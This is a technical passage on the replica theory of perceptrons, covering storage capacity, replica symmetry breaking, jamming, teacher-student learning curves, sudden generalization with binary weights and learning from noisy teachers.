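Below a load of 0.83, the entropy stays positive down to zero temperature, so there is no T_c, replica symmetry holds, and weight vectors without errors exist. Above 0.83, the entropy vanishes at some positive T_c. Below that temperature, the entropy stays at zero and the number of errors keeps the positive value it had at T_c. The capacity is therefore the load at which the replica-symmetric entropy vanishes at zero temperature. The overlap of the same faulty solution gives the wrong capacity.

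The same freezing occurs in Derrida's random energy model, a spin glass in which each configuration has an independent random energy. At half of T_c, two independent draws from the Boltzmann distribution give the same configuration half of the time. Krauth and Mézard stressed that the perceptron's energies are not independent, since similar weight vectors fail on similar examples, yet the perceptron freezes just as completely.

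They could not show that their solution was exact, but adding a second step of RSB produced nothing new at the loads they examined, between 0.83 and 1.015. Their threshold also agreed with simulations at a much higher load of 10, where the largest attainable margin was −1.508 in theory and −1.52 ± 0.02 in the simulations. Later numerical estimates and eventually a proof supported the capacity of 0.833.

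Györgyi describes a shortcut to the same result, in which José Fontanari and Ronny Meir fixed the number of errors instead of the temperature and recovered Krauth and Mézard's values without breaking replica symmetry. The vanishing-entropy condition also works for other restricted weights. In *Capacity of neural networks with discrete synaptic couplings*, Gutfreund and Stein used it for weights of 0 or 1, for weights with several evenly spaced levels and for continuous weights confined to an interval.

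### Frozen solutions

Typical binary solutions are isolated from one another at every positive load below capacity, even though replica symmetry holds there. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2025) cites this as the standard example of a gap in the distribution of overlaps.

A rough count explains the isolation. Flipping one weight changes the stability of every example by 2/√N, up or down. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, this change is 0.02, and a typical solution has so many examples within 0.02 of the boundary that one flip misclassifies several dozen. The chance that a flip misclassifies none is so small that probably none of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution.

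The number of ways to flip k of a solution's N weights grows roughly as e^(k ln(N/k)), while the chance that a given combination still classifies every example correctly falls as e^(−c√(kN)) for some constant c. When k is a small fraction of N, the fall outweighs the growth, so such flips are unlikely to produce another solution. The nearest other solution therefore differs in a number of weights proportional to N.

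A single overlap can still describe these isolated points because there are exponentially many of them. Two random draws practically never give the same point, so an overlap of 1 has probability zero. In Parisi's scheme, this is one-step RSB with m = 1, which gives the same volume as replica symmetry. A few configurations carry enough weight for repeated draws to coincide only above capacity and at low temperature.

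Isolation makes typical solutions very hard to find by local search, but algorithms can find rare solutions that lie in dense clusters. Annesi and colleagues distinguish the gap between typical solutions from the overlap gap property, a stronger condition in which no pair of solutions has an overlap in some intermediate range. In the binary perceptron, researchers conjecture that this condition begins only at a load of about 0.77.

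### Choosing which inputs to use

Counting discrete choices also shows how many random labels a perceptron can fit when its inputs are selected from a larger set. Suppose it may use only ρN of N available inputs. With a random selection, it can fit 2ρN random labels, by the usual formula. An analyst who searches through many selections can fit more, and may then mistake the fit for a real pattern. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) calculated how many more in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, where the load α is the number of examples per available input, not per adjustable weight.

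Each selection of inputs has a Gardner volume V. As a power m goes to zero, V^m tends to 1 if V is positive and to 0 if V is zero, so the sum of V^m over all selections counts those that can fit the data. Xu and colleagues calculated the typical logarithm of this count. Their overlap matrix has one value for two weight vectors that use the same inputs and another for two that use different ones, much like the matrix in one-step replica symmetry breaking.

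Below α = ρ every selection works, because a perceptron with ρN inputs can produce any labelling of ρN points in general position. Between ρ and 2ρ a few selections fail, but too few to affect the logarithm of the number that work. At ρ = 0.5, for instance, about 2^N selections work up to a load of 1. Above 2ρ typical selections fail, but exponentially many exceptional ones work. The capacity is the load at which the logarithm of their number reaches zero.

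The replica-symmetric solution is unstable once α exceeds 2ρ, so the predicted capacity is only approximate. Exhaustive search for the best inputs is not feasible in large networks, so Xu and colleagues used a greedy algorithm that adds inputs one at a time, on networks with 64, 128 and 256 available inputs. It fitted more than 2ρN examples but fell short of the predicted capacity, and it found no solutions beyond a load of about 1.5. The experiment confirms that selecting inputs raises the capacity, but it cannot show how accurate the predicted curve is.

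### The fewest errors above capacity

Above a load of 2, the natural goal for a perceptron with continuous weights is to minimize the number of errors. Gardner and Derrida's finite-temperature calculation gives this minimum in the limit T → 0.

The replica-symmetric result has a simple interpretation. Before the weights adapt to a particular example, its stability t is Gaussian. If t is below κ, the weights can either raise it to exactly κ or give the example up. Raising it costs an amount proportional to (κ−t)², while giving it up costs one error. Examples that fall short by less than some distance a are worth rescuing, and the rest are not. The distance a follows from

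α ∫_{κ−a}^{κ} Dt (κ−t)² = 1,

and the fraction of examples given up is H(a−κ). If a is infinite, no example is given up and the equation becomes Gardner's formula for the capacity. At a load of 3 and zero margin, a is about 1.85 and the perceptron gives up about 3% of the examples.

This solution is unstable. Correcting an example that falls short by exactly a is no better or worse than leaving it as an error, so the slightest change in the weights can reverse the choice. The example's response L″ is therefore infinite, and Λ is infinite too because the replica-symmetric density of examples at that distance is positive. Other groups tried one and then two steps of RSB, and both solutions were still unstable. Györgyi credits Whyte and Sherrington with the proof that no finite number of steps gives a stable solution.

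Györgyi and Reimann proposed full replica symmetry breaking in *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron*. In their solution, the density of examples falls continuously to zero at the critical distance, which removes the source of the instability. At a load of 3, the overlaps of near-optimal weight vectors at low temperature range from about 0.75 to almost 1.

Replica symmetry breaking changes the minimum number of errors only slightly. With a load of 1 and a required margin of 1, where Gardner's capacity is 0.52, the replica-symmetric equations give a minimum failure rate of 13.1% and full RSB gives 13.6%. Györgyi and Reimann compared the full RSB value with a search on networks of 500 and 1,000 weights, which always tried to correct the failing example closest to the margin. It failed on about 15% of the examples, compared with 21% in an earlier simulation. The search gives only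 an upper limit on the minimum, because finding the true minimum is an NP-complete problem, with no known efficient algorithm. The results are therefore consistent with full RSB but cannot distinguish it from the slightly lower replica-symmetric value.

### Negative margins and jamming

With a negative margin κ, an example may lie on the wrong side of the boundary, up to a distance |κ| from it. This makes the task easier, but the set of solutions is no longer convex. Each example excludes a cap smaller than half the sphere, and two solutions can lie on opposite sides of that cap.

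This picture connects the perceptron with jamming, in which loose grains become rigid as they are packed more tightly. The weight vector is like a particle moving on the sphere, and the caps are obstacles. Adding examples adds obstacles, and raising the margin makes each obstacle larger. At capacity the particle has no room left. Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi called this the simplest model of jamming, and they and their colleagues found that its critical exponents are the same as those for spheres packed in many dimensions.

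Gardner's formula cannot give the capacity here because it puts too many examples exactly at the margin. At capacity, the replica-symmetric solution raises every example with t below κ to exactly κ, so α_c(κ)H(−κ) examples per weight lie at the margin. This number exceeds 1, but N weights can generally satisfy at most N such equalities.

| Margin κ | Capacity from Gardner's formula | Examples at the margin, per weight |
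|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4.77 | 1.47 |
| −1 | 13.3 | 2.11 |

The last column also gives the value of Λ as q approaches 1. For every negative margin this value exceeds 1, so replica symmetry breaks before the load reaches capacity, and Gardner's values are too high.

Franz and co-workers mapped the resulting phases in 2017. At low loads a single overlap suffices at any margin. What happens as the load rises depends on how negative the margin is:

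- For slightly negative margins, the single overlap spreads continuously into a range of values, and the solutions go directly into a phase with full RSB.
- For more negative margins, the solutions first separate into clusters with one-step RSB, again through a continuous transition. Full RSB appears at a higher load.
- For very negative margins, the solutions break up abruptly into exponentially many clusters while the total volume still follows the replica-symmetric formula. At a higher load a few clusters dominate, with m below 1. At a still higher load each cluster divides into subclusters at every scale. Physicists call this last stage a Gardner phase, after a transition that Gardner had found in spin glasses in 1985.

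The abrupt break-up resembles that of the binary perceptron below capacity, except that each cluster has nonzero volume instead of being a single point. Györgyi and Reimann had found a related sequence in a limit of high temperature and high load, where one-step RSB appeared only when the absolute value of the margin was larger than 2.

Annesi and colleagues added a line to this map and calculated the capacity with full RSB. They approximated the continuous function q(x) by a staircase of 100 steps and tracked how fast the logarithm of the volume falls as the margin rises. This rate, a pressure in the jamming picture, should diverge as 1/(α_c − α), so its inverse should fall linearly to zero at the capacity. The scaling has no proof, but their numerical solutions follow it closely.

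Their new line separates full RSB with a continuous range of overlaps from the Gardner phase, where the range has a gap. To locate it, they raised the load at a fixed margin until the slope of q(x) at the start of its rising part became negative. Since q(x) cannot decrease, a negative slope means the true q(x) must jump.

Ahmed El Alaoui and Mark Sellke proved that an algorithm called incremental approximate message passing finds solutions all the way to capacity if the overlaps of typical solutions have no gap. A gap removes this guarantee, but it does not always make solutions hard to find. Adding invented examples or demanding a larger margin makes a problem harder, but any solution to the harder problem also solves the original one. Annesi and colleagues point out that for some loads and margins, this change moves a problem from the gapped region into the region without a gap, where the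 algorithm provably works.

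## Learning curves for a perceptron taught by a perceptron

Gardner's calculation gives a learning curve when the labels come from a teacher perceptron rather than being random. The teacher's weight vector B, of length √N, fits every example, so there is no capacity limit. The calculation instead gives the overlap R = w·B/N between the teacher and a student w from the version space, which determines the generalisation error through ε = arccos(R)/π.

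### The teacher as an extra replica

The volume V is again the fraction of student weight vectors that fit all P examples, and the replica calculation requires the probability that n students all fit one random example. A student fits an example when its output matches the teacher's, so the teacher enters the average like one more replica. With replica symmetry there are two overlaps, q between two students and R between a student and the teacher.

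Both terms of Gardner's formula change. In the entropy term, each student has a fixed component along B, and only the rest of its weight vector is free. The free parts of two students each have squared length 1 − R², and their overlap is q − R². For vectors on this smaller sphere, Gardner's entropy term is ½[(q−R²)/(1−q) + ln(1−q)].

In the energy term, the students' stabilities have a shared part −√q t, as before. But the teacher's output is correlated with this shared part. For a given t, it has the required sign with probability H(Rt/√(q−R²)), so some values of t now count for more than others. The result is

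g(q, R) = ½[(q−R²)/(1−q) + ln(1−q)] + 2α ∫Dt H(Rt/√(q−R²)) ln H(√q t/√(1−q)).

The quenched average of ln V, divided by N, is the stationary value of g, which is a minimum over q and a maximum over R. If R = 0, the first H is one half and we recover Gardner's formula for random labels, because the teacher's labels are effectively random for a student that has no overlap with the teacher.

### Why the two overlaps are equal

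In Gibbs learning, the student is a random member of the version space. If the teacher was drawn at random from the whole sphere, then once the examples are known, every weight vector in the version space is equally likely to have been the teacher. The teacher's overlap with a student therefore has the same distribution as the overlap of two students, so R = q. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, list this equality among what physicists call the Nishimori conditions. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* uses R = q for a teacher with uncorrelated weights, and treats replica symmetry as exact for Gibbs learning. The argument requires the student's assumptions to match how the teacher was chosen. It fails, for example, when a student trained at a positive temperature learns from a noiseless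 teacher.

Setting R = q leaves one variable:

g(q) = ½[q + ln(1−q)] + 2α ∫Dt H(u) ln H(u), with u = √q t/√(1−q).

This function already appears in Gardner's calculation, where it multiplies n − 1 when the number of replicas n is close to 1. Here the n students and the teacher make n + 1 replicas, so letting n go to zero corresponds to letting the number of replicas in Gardner's calculation approach 1 from above. For the same reason, the value sought is a maximum over q, without the reversal that occurs in the storage problem.

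The energy term describes how a new example shrinks the version space. The new input splits the space into two parts, of relative size H(u) and 1 − H(u), according to the label each student gives it. A random label is equally likely to keep either part, whereas the teacher's label keeps the part containing the teacher. Since the teacher acts as a random member of the version space, that is more likely to be the larger part, and the space shrinks more slowly than with random labels. At large loads, a new example lowers ln V by about 1/α on average, so with ten examples per weight it removes roughly a tenth of the volume.

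At the maximum, the derivative of g vanishes, and after an integration by parts this condition becomes

R = (α/π) √(1−R) ∫Dt e^(−Rt²/2)/H(√R t).

Together with ε = arccos(R)/π, this is the learning curve for Gibbs learning. At small loads the integral is close to 2, and R grows as 2α/π. At large loads R approaches 1 and the integral tends to 2.264, so √(1−R) ≈ π/(2.264α). For small angles ε ≈ √(2(1−R))/π, and therefore

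ε ≈ √2/(2.264α) ≈ 0.625/α.

Solving the full equation at α = 10 gives R = 0.981 and an error of 6.2%, close to the 6.25% from the large-α formula.

### Hebb's rule and least squares

Hebb's rule needs no replicas. F. Vallet analysed it for this problem in 1989. The student's weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every example contributes |B·x|/√N along the teacher's direction, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so after P examples the component along the teacher is P√(2/π). In the other directions the contributions have random signs and add up to a vector of length about √(PN). The angle θ between student and teacher therefore satisfies

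tan θ = √(π/(2α)), and ε = θ/π.

At α = 10 the error of Hebb's rule is 12.0%. For large α it approaches 1/√(2πα) ≈ 0.40/√α, as in Horner and Kühn's review *Neural Networks*. Hebb's rule therefore needs four times as many examples to halve the error, while Gibbs learning needs only twice as many. The Hebbian sum gives every example the same weight, including those the student would get right anyway, and its random part averages out only as fast as a mean of independent numbers.

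With few examples, however, Hebb's rule does better than a random member of the version space. At a load of 1, its error is 28.6%, compared with 33.8% for the random member, even though the latter fits all the training examples. The two curves cross between loads of 2 and 3.

Least-squares regression also has an error that falls only as 1/√α, because it treats the labels as a linear function of the input plus noise. The linear part of a ±1 label has variance 2/π, and the remaining 1 − 2/π acts as the noise. For α > 1 this gives

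tan² θ = (π/2 − 1)/(α − 1).

The error is 7.9% at α = 10 and then falls as 0.24/√α, as Aubin and colleagues also found. At α = 1 the denominator vanishes and the error rises to 50%, because the regression has just enough weights to reproduce the labels exactly and so fits all the noise. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, removes this peak. Aubin and colleagues noticed that the best penalty is about 0.5708 at every load. This is π/2 − 1, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the linear part. With the best penalty, the error still falls as 0.24/√α.

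### Averaging over the version space

Bayes-optimal prediction gives a new input the label that most students in the version space give it. The teacher is equally likely to be any of these students, so this label is more likely to be correct than the other, and no other rule can have a lower average error.

If a fraction p of the version space is in the minority on some input, the majority vote is wrong with probability p. A random (Gibbs) student is wrong when it disagrees with the teacher, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). This lies between p and 2p, so the Gibbs student errs at least as often as the vote and at most twice as often. The argument does not use any property of perceptrons. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues studied the same two rules for general classes of targets, with a prior distribution over the possible targets.

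For the perceptron, geometry gives the exact ratio. Let w̄ be the mean of all the students in the version space, its centre of mass. Each student is w̄ plus a deviation, and in high dimensions the deviations are nearly perpendicular to w̄ and to one another. They carry no information about the teacher, so a random student adds pure noise to w̄. On a new input, the values of w·x across the version space are Gaussian around w̄·x, so the majority agrees with the sign of w̄·x. The mean has length √q relative to a single student. Its normalised overlap with the teacher is therefore R/√q, and

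ε_Bayes = arccos(R/√q)/π.

*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) cites this formula and points out that the Bayesian error is below a single student's at any temperature and load. In Gibbs learning R = q, so the overlap between the teacher and the centre of mass is √R. At α = 10 this overlap is 0.991, and the Bayesian error is 4.4%. The teacher and a typical student are then each 7.8 degrees from the centre of mass and 11.1 degrees apart. As these angles shrink, the deviations of the teacher and the student from the centre of mass become the two equal short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the ratio of the student's error to the Bayesian error tends to √2. Dividing the Gibbs error of 0.625/α by √2 gives a Bayesian error of about 0.442/α, which agrees with the 0.4417/α of Aubin and colleagues. Manfred Opper and David Haussler first derived the Bayesian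 learning curve in 1991.

In the limit of large N, the perceptron with weights w̄ has the same error as the Bayes-optimal classifier. Horner and Kühn remark that no simple perceptron can implement this classifier, which is correct for a network of finite size because the boundary at which the vote changes is not exactly a hyperplane. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* describes a cost function that is minimised at w̄, so gradient descent can find these weights without sampling many members of the version space. Aubin and colleagues constructed a loss and a penalty from the known distribution of teachers, and proved that minimising them gives the Bayes-optimal error.

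### Maximum margin

A student can also be chosen to keep all the training examples as far as possible from its boundary. Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and co-workers calculated the learning curve of this maximum-margin perceptron in 1990. The calculation follows Gardner's for a positive margin κ, where the last solution disappears as q reaches 1. With a teacher, her condition becomes

1 − R² = 2α ∫_{−∞}^{κ} Dt H(−Rt/√(1−R²)) (κ−t)².

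This equation gives the largest margin a student with overlap R can have, and the maximum-margin student has the R for which this margin is greatest. At α = 10, this student has R = 0.988, a margin of 0.10 and an error of 4.9%. For large α, the margin shrinks as 1/α and the error approaches 0.50/α, where 0.50 is the constant that Aubin and colleagues derived.

The maximum-margin student does better than a random one because it stays away from the edges of the version space, but it is not at the centre of mass. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* reports that some examples lie arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal perceptron's boundary. The perceptron's weight vector is therefore near the edge of the version space, which suggests that this space is far from spherical. The teacher is even closer to the edge. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, about 800 examples lie within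 0.1 of the teacher's boundary, and the maximum-margin student has to put all of them at least that far from its own boundary. A student that tolerates a few examples on the wrong side can therefore come closer to the teacher than the maximum-margin student does.

Common training methods come close to the optimum. Logistic regression minimises a smooth penalty for small or negative stabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. As the weight penalty goes to zero, its solution for separable data approaches the maximum-margin student. Aubin and colleagues found that, with the best weight penalty at each load, its error is only about 10⁻⁵ above the Bayes-optimal one, and their simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the predicted curves. They cautioned that the data here are noiseless and always separable, and that logistic regression did very badly on a rule that no hyperplane can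 represent. Horner and Kühn report that the error of Rosenblatt's original rule also falls as 1/α.

### The worst student that fits the data

How badly can a student do if it fits every example? Urbanczik writes its error as arccos(R_c)/π, where R_c is the lowest overlap with the teacher that the data still allow. The maximum-margin condition above determines R_c if κ is set to zero. In terms of the angle θ between student and teacher, the integral has a closed form:

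sin² θ = (α/π)(θ − sin θ cos θ).

At α = 2 the solution is θ = π/2, so up to that load some students fit all the data but do no better than guessing. This load equals Gardner's capacity because the labels look random relative to a student perpendicular to the teacher. At α = 1 the worst student is wrong on 65% of new inputs. For large α, θ ≈ 3π/(2α), which gives an error of 1.5/α.

Above a load of 2, these values are only upper bounds. When a student has a fixed positive overlap with the teacher, its component along the teacher favors the correct label on every example, which acts like a negative margin on the remaining weights. The set of students with this overlap is not convex, and replica symmetry fails. As in the storage problem, the replica-symmetric volume is too large, so the formula's worst student is slightly worse than any that exists.

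| Learning rule | Error at α = 1 | At α = 10 | At α = 100 | For large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | 28.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 0.40/√α |
| Least squares, no penalty | 50% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 0.24/√α |
| Gibbs learning | 33.8% | 6.2% | 0.62% | 0.625/α |
| Maximum margin | 26.6% | 4.9% | 0.50% | 0.50/α |
| Bayes-optimal | 25.4% | 4.4% | 0.44% | 0.44/α |
| Worst student that fits the data | 65% | at most 14.6% | at most 1.5% | at most 1.5/α |

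At large loads α, the generalization error falls as 1/α for every student that fits the data. The choice of student changes only the constant, by a factor of at most about 3.4 between the best and the worst.

### Two shortcuts

Two approximations give the form of the Gibbs curve without replicas. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, studied both approximations for students drawn from the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T.

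The annealed approximation averages the volume over training sets before taking the logarithm. A student at angle θ agrees with the teacher on P independent examples with probability (1 − θ/π)^P, and the share of weight vectors at that angle is proportional to (sin θ)^N, apart from factors that do not matter for large N. The average volume is therefore largest at the θ that maximises

ln sin θ + α ln(1 − θ/π), which gives cot θ = α/(π − θ).

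For large loads the error is 1/α, which follows from the competition between the two terms. Confining N weights to within a small angle θ of the teacher reduces the log volume by N ln(1/θ), while the penalty from P examples for a student at that angle is about Pθ/π. The sum of the reduction and the penalty is smallest when θ/π = N/P.

The annealed approximation gives the right power of α, but its constant is 1 instead of 0.625. At α = 10 the annealed error is 8.9%, compared with the exact 6.2%. The annealed average overweights unusual training sets that leave a large version space, which contains more students far from the teacher.

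The second shortcut is the high-temperature limit. Here T and α both go to infinity while α/T stays fixed. Each example then has only a slight influence on the student, but there are so many of them that the number of training errors can be replaced by its average, Pε. The randomness of the training set disappears, and with it the need for replicas. The quantity to maximise is ln sin θ − (α/T)θ/π, so

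tan θ = πT/α.

In the high-temperature limit, the error falls as T/α. The annealed approximation becomes exact because fluctuations vanish, making the average of the logarithm of the partition function equal to the logarithm of its average. The student learns very little from each example in this limit, so the result does not precisely describe a student that fits the data perfectly.

*Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* applies both approximations to a number of perceptrons that learn from a teacher of their own type. The earlier *Learning from examples in large neural networks* derived the inverse law for any training error that is a smooth function of continuous weights. The number of misclassified examples is not a smooth function, but the perceptron's learning curve has the same power when this number is the training error. The approximations are therefore good enough for the shape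 of the curve when the student can represent the rule and the weights are continuous, but not for the constants, or for comparing learning rules that differ only in their constants. Seung and colleagues found that both approximations generally give the wrong shape as well when the student cannot represent the rule.

### Comparison with worst-case bounds

The bound based on the VC dimension holds for every input distribution and every student that fits the data. For a large perceptron, a standard version is

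ε ≤ (2/α) log₂(2eα).

At α = 10 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. At α = 100 it is 18%, while even the worst student on Gaussian inputs has an error of at most 1.5%. The bound and the replica result differ by a large constant and a logarithm, but both contain the factor 1/α.

Recent comparisons report a bigger gap because they use a different bound. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, and later Aubin and colleagues, used uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between the generalisation error and the training error for all weight vectors at once, including those that misclassify many training examples. This difference can be of order 1/√α. Aubin and colleagues point to a replica calculation in which some weight vectors have a gap of that size, so no better uniform bound is possible. But at large loads these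 weight vectors cannot fit all the data, because the VC bound above rules out errors that large for students that do. Comparing 1/α with 1/√α therefore mixes the difference between typical and worst-case data with the difference between students that fit the data and all students.

The Rademacher complexity used in these comparisons takes the input distribution into account. Abbara and colleagues showed that it equals 1 − 2e, where e is the smallest fraction of errors attainable on random labels, which Gardner and Derrida had calculated above capacity. Up to a load of α = 2, e is zero and the complexity is 1, so the bound gives no information. At α = 10 the replica-symmetric calculation gives e ≈ 15.8% and a complexity of 0.68, which replica symmetry breaking lowers somewhat. The errors in the table are around 5%. The bound is loose because it must also hold for labels that follow no rule.

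This link also provides a test of the replica calculation. Abbara and colleagues proved that the perceptron's Rademacher complexity falls as 1/√α, using the VC dimension for the upper bound and Hebb's rule for the lower bound. The replica-symmetric solution gives α^(−1/3), so it must be wrong at large loads, but one-step replica symmetry breaking appears to give the correct exponent.

Margin-based bounds do no better here. Aubin and colleagues examined the bound 4/(κ√α). Since the largest margin κ shrinks as 1/α, this bound grows with the number of examples and is already about 13 at α = 10.

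Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the limited practical use of such bounds to the many pathological cases they include. The 1/α law depends on the assumed input distribution. Gaussian inputs often fall very close to the teacher's boundary, so a student at a small angle θ to the teacher misclassifies a fraction θ/π of all inputs. If there were no inputs near the boundary, the error would fall much faster than θ as the student approached the teacher, and the learning curve would no longer follow 1/α.

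## Sudden learning, noisy teachers and unlearnable rules

When a student with continuous weights learns from a teacher, its error falls gradually, as 1/α. If the weights of both perceptrons can only be +1 or −1, the error falls gradually to about 26% and then drops straight to zero. Györgyi and, independently, Sompolinsky and colleagues published this result in 1990.

### Error cost against entropy

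The high-temperature limit shows most simply why binary weights cause a jump. In this limit the student minimises the free energy (here per weight and divided by T)

F(R) = (α/T) ε(R) − s(R), with ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

The first term is the cost of the student's errors. The second is the entropy, the logarithm of the number of binary weight vectors with overlap R, divided by N:

s(R) = −½(1+R) ln[½(1+R)] − ½(1−R) ln[½(1−R)].

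At R = 1 both terms are zero, because the teacher makes no errors and only one set of weights matches it exactly. This point is a local minimum at every load, because close to the teacher the error term increases faster than the entropy. If a small fraction δ of the student's weights differ from the teacher's, the error is about (2/π)√δ, while the entropy is only about δ ln(1/δ). With 1,000 weights, a single wrong weight already gives an error of 2%.

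*Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) makes the same comparison in terms of the error ε. For binary weights, the entropy near zero error is of order ε² ln(1/ε), which is much smaller than the cost. For continuous weights, the entropy falls to minus infinity as ln ε, so the student can approach the teacher but never reach it.

At low loads, F has a second, deeper minimum at R < 1, where the students make errors but are exponentially numerous. According to Kinzel, the two minima become equally deep at α/T = 1.69, and the equilibrium error drops from about 30% to zero. The minimum at R < 1 persists until α/T = 2.08, when its error has fallen to about 19%. The jump in equilibrium error between two competing states is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

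At zero temperature, the replica calculation includes only students that fit every example, and it gives α ≈ 1.245 for the jump. Below this load, exponentially many students fit the data, so one chosen at random is almost never the teacher. Above it, only the teacher fits. No method could identify the teacher before α = 1, because its weights contain N bits and each label supplies at most one.

Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, used a simpler count to find an upper limit for the transition. They showed that the expected number of wrong students that fit all the examples vanishes for α above 1.448 but grows exponentially below it. Between 1.245 and 1.448, rare training sets that leave many wrong students dominate this average.

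### The poor state that outlives the jump

Above a load of 1.245 the examples determine the teacher, but a student that improves its weights step by step may not find it. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the teacher is as isolated as the other typical solutions and differs from them only in its generalisation error. A student with one wrong weight out of 1,000 fails on about 26 of 1,300 training examples, so the training error falls steeply only in the last few steps.

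The student can therefore remain in a metastable state, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. The replica-symmetric equations have a poor solution up to α ≈ 1.492. But *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) points out that this solution has negative entropy beyond the jump, so replica symmetry cannot describe the poor state there.

The students in this state make a few training errors and freeze as Krauth and Mézard described for random labels above capacity. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre used one-step replica symmetry breaking and found that the frozen state disappears at α = 1.67, correcting an earlier value of 1.63 from Seung and colleagues. Message passing from a random start finds the teacher only above the replica-symmetric value of about 1.49.

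In *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022), the student learns a probability distribution over binary weights instead of the weights themselves. This makes the transition to perfect generalisation continuous and removes the metastable state, although the error reaches zero only at a load of about 1.7.

### Three classes and periodic outputs

The jump also occurs with more than two classes. In *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues, 2022), the teacher has one weight vector per class and assigns each input to the class whose vector has the largest dot product with it. The overlaps between k classes form a matrix of size k − 1 instead of a single number.

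For three classes and binary weights, the Bayes-optimal error jumps to zero at about α = 2.45 examples per input dimension, and the poor state lasts until 2.89. For two classes, these values are 1.249 and 1.493. Cornacchia and colleagues explain that the three-class values are nearly twice as large because, with k classes, the student has to recover k − 1 independent sets of binary weights. With Gaussian weights, the error curve is smooth and falls as 1/α, as it does for two classes.

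Generalization can also jump in a perceptron with continuous weights if the output rule is complicated enough. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, studied a teacher and student with the output sgn(sin(λh)), where h = w·x/√N. The labels alternate between parallel stripes, which become narrower as λ increases. Each label looks almost random to a student far from the teacher, but a student close to the teacher can use every stripe boundary as it would use the boundary of an ordinary perceptron.

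The learning curve has a jump if λ exceeds 1.944. At λ = 3, the error drops from just under 50% to 19% at a load of 3.21 and then falls smoothly towards the 0.625/α of ordinary Gibbs learning. The load at the jump grows only logarithmically with λ, but the high-error state persists up to a load of order e^(λ²)/λ⁴. The weights here are continuous, so a jump doesn't require binary weights, though the continuous weights do keep the error above zero after the jump.

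### A classification of learning curves

Seung and colleagues assumed that the high-temperature and annealed approximations work as well for multilayer networks as for perceptrons, and used this to classify the possible learning curves for learnable rules. The form of the curve depends on how the entropy s(ε) of students with error ε behaves near zero error. Minimising (α/T)ε − s(ε) gives the main cases:

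- If s falls to minus infinity as c ln ε, the error decays as cT/α. This is the case for networks with continuous weights.
- If s goes to zero as ε^x, with x between 0 and 1, the error decays as (T/α)^(1/(1−x)), which is faster than 1/α.
- If s goes to zero in proportion to ε, the error can reach zero continuously at a finite load.
- If s goes to zero faster than ε, zero error is always a local minimum, and the error jumps to zero. The binary perceptron belongs here.

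Haussler and colleagues later derived rigorous bounds on learning curves that can show both jumps and power laws.

### Noisy labels and noisy inputs

When the teacher is noisy, the student's error on new noisy labels cannot fall below the teacher's own. If each label is reversed with probability p, a student that disagrees with the noiseless teacher on a fraction ε of inputs disagrees with a fraction p + (1−2p)ε of the noisy labels. In the high-temperature limit, the noise therefore just multiplies the error term by 1 − 2p, so with p = 0.1 the student needs 25% more examples than it would without noise. A student with binary weights still jumps, and after the jump it matches the noiseless teacher exactly.

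In Sporre's model, the student receives only N of the teacher's M inputs, and the hidden ones act as Gaussian noise on the teacher's weighted sum. With γ = √(N/M), the student's error is arccos(γR)/π, which cannot fall below arccos(γ)/π.

This noise changes the cost near R = 1. If a small fraction δ of the weights are wrong, the additional error is now proportional to δ instead of √δ. The entropy, still about δ ln(1/δ), exceeds this cost when δ is small enough. The good state therefore moves slightly away from R = 1, and it exists only once there are enough examples. The loads in this table come from Sporre's one-step calculation:

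| Share of inputs hidden | Lowest possible error | Good state appears | Good state takes over | Poor state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| 0.96% | 3.1% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Hiding about 1% of the inputs is enough to remove the jump, so the error falls smoothly towards its lowest value. In the high-temperature limit, removing the jump requires hiding about 7% of them.

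### Rules the student cannot represent

A rule can be unlearnable even without noise if the student cannot represent the teacher's weights. For example, a binary student cannot copy a teacher with Gaussian weights. At best, it matches the sign of each weight, which gives an overlap of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and an error of 20.6%. The learning curve has no jump, because many of the teacher's weights are close to zero and the student gets their signs right only gradually. A continuous student can represent a binary teacher, but its error follows the ordinary 1/α curve because learning does not use the fact that the teacher's weights are binary.

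A teacher may also have a threshold b, so that it outputs +1 only if h exceeds b. The best student without a threshold has R = 1 but mislabels every input with h between 0 and b. At b = 0.5, that is 19% of inputs. Giving the student a threshold makes the rule learnable.

Such a teacher produces classes of unequal size, as is common in anomaly detection. *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection* (2025) solved a perceptron model of this problem with the replica method. The best share of anomalies in the training set depended on how rare anomalies are under the rule, the amount of data and the noise in learning, and was generally not 50%.

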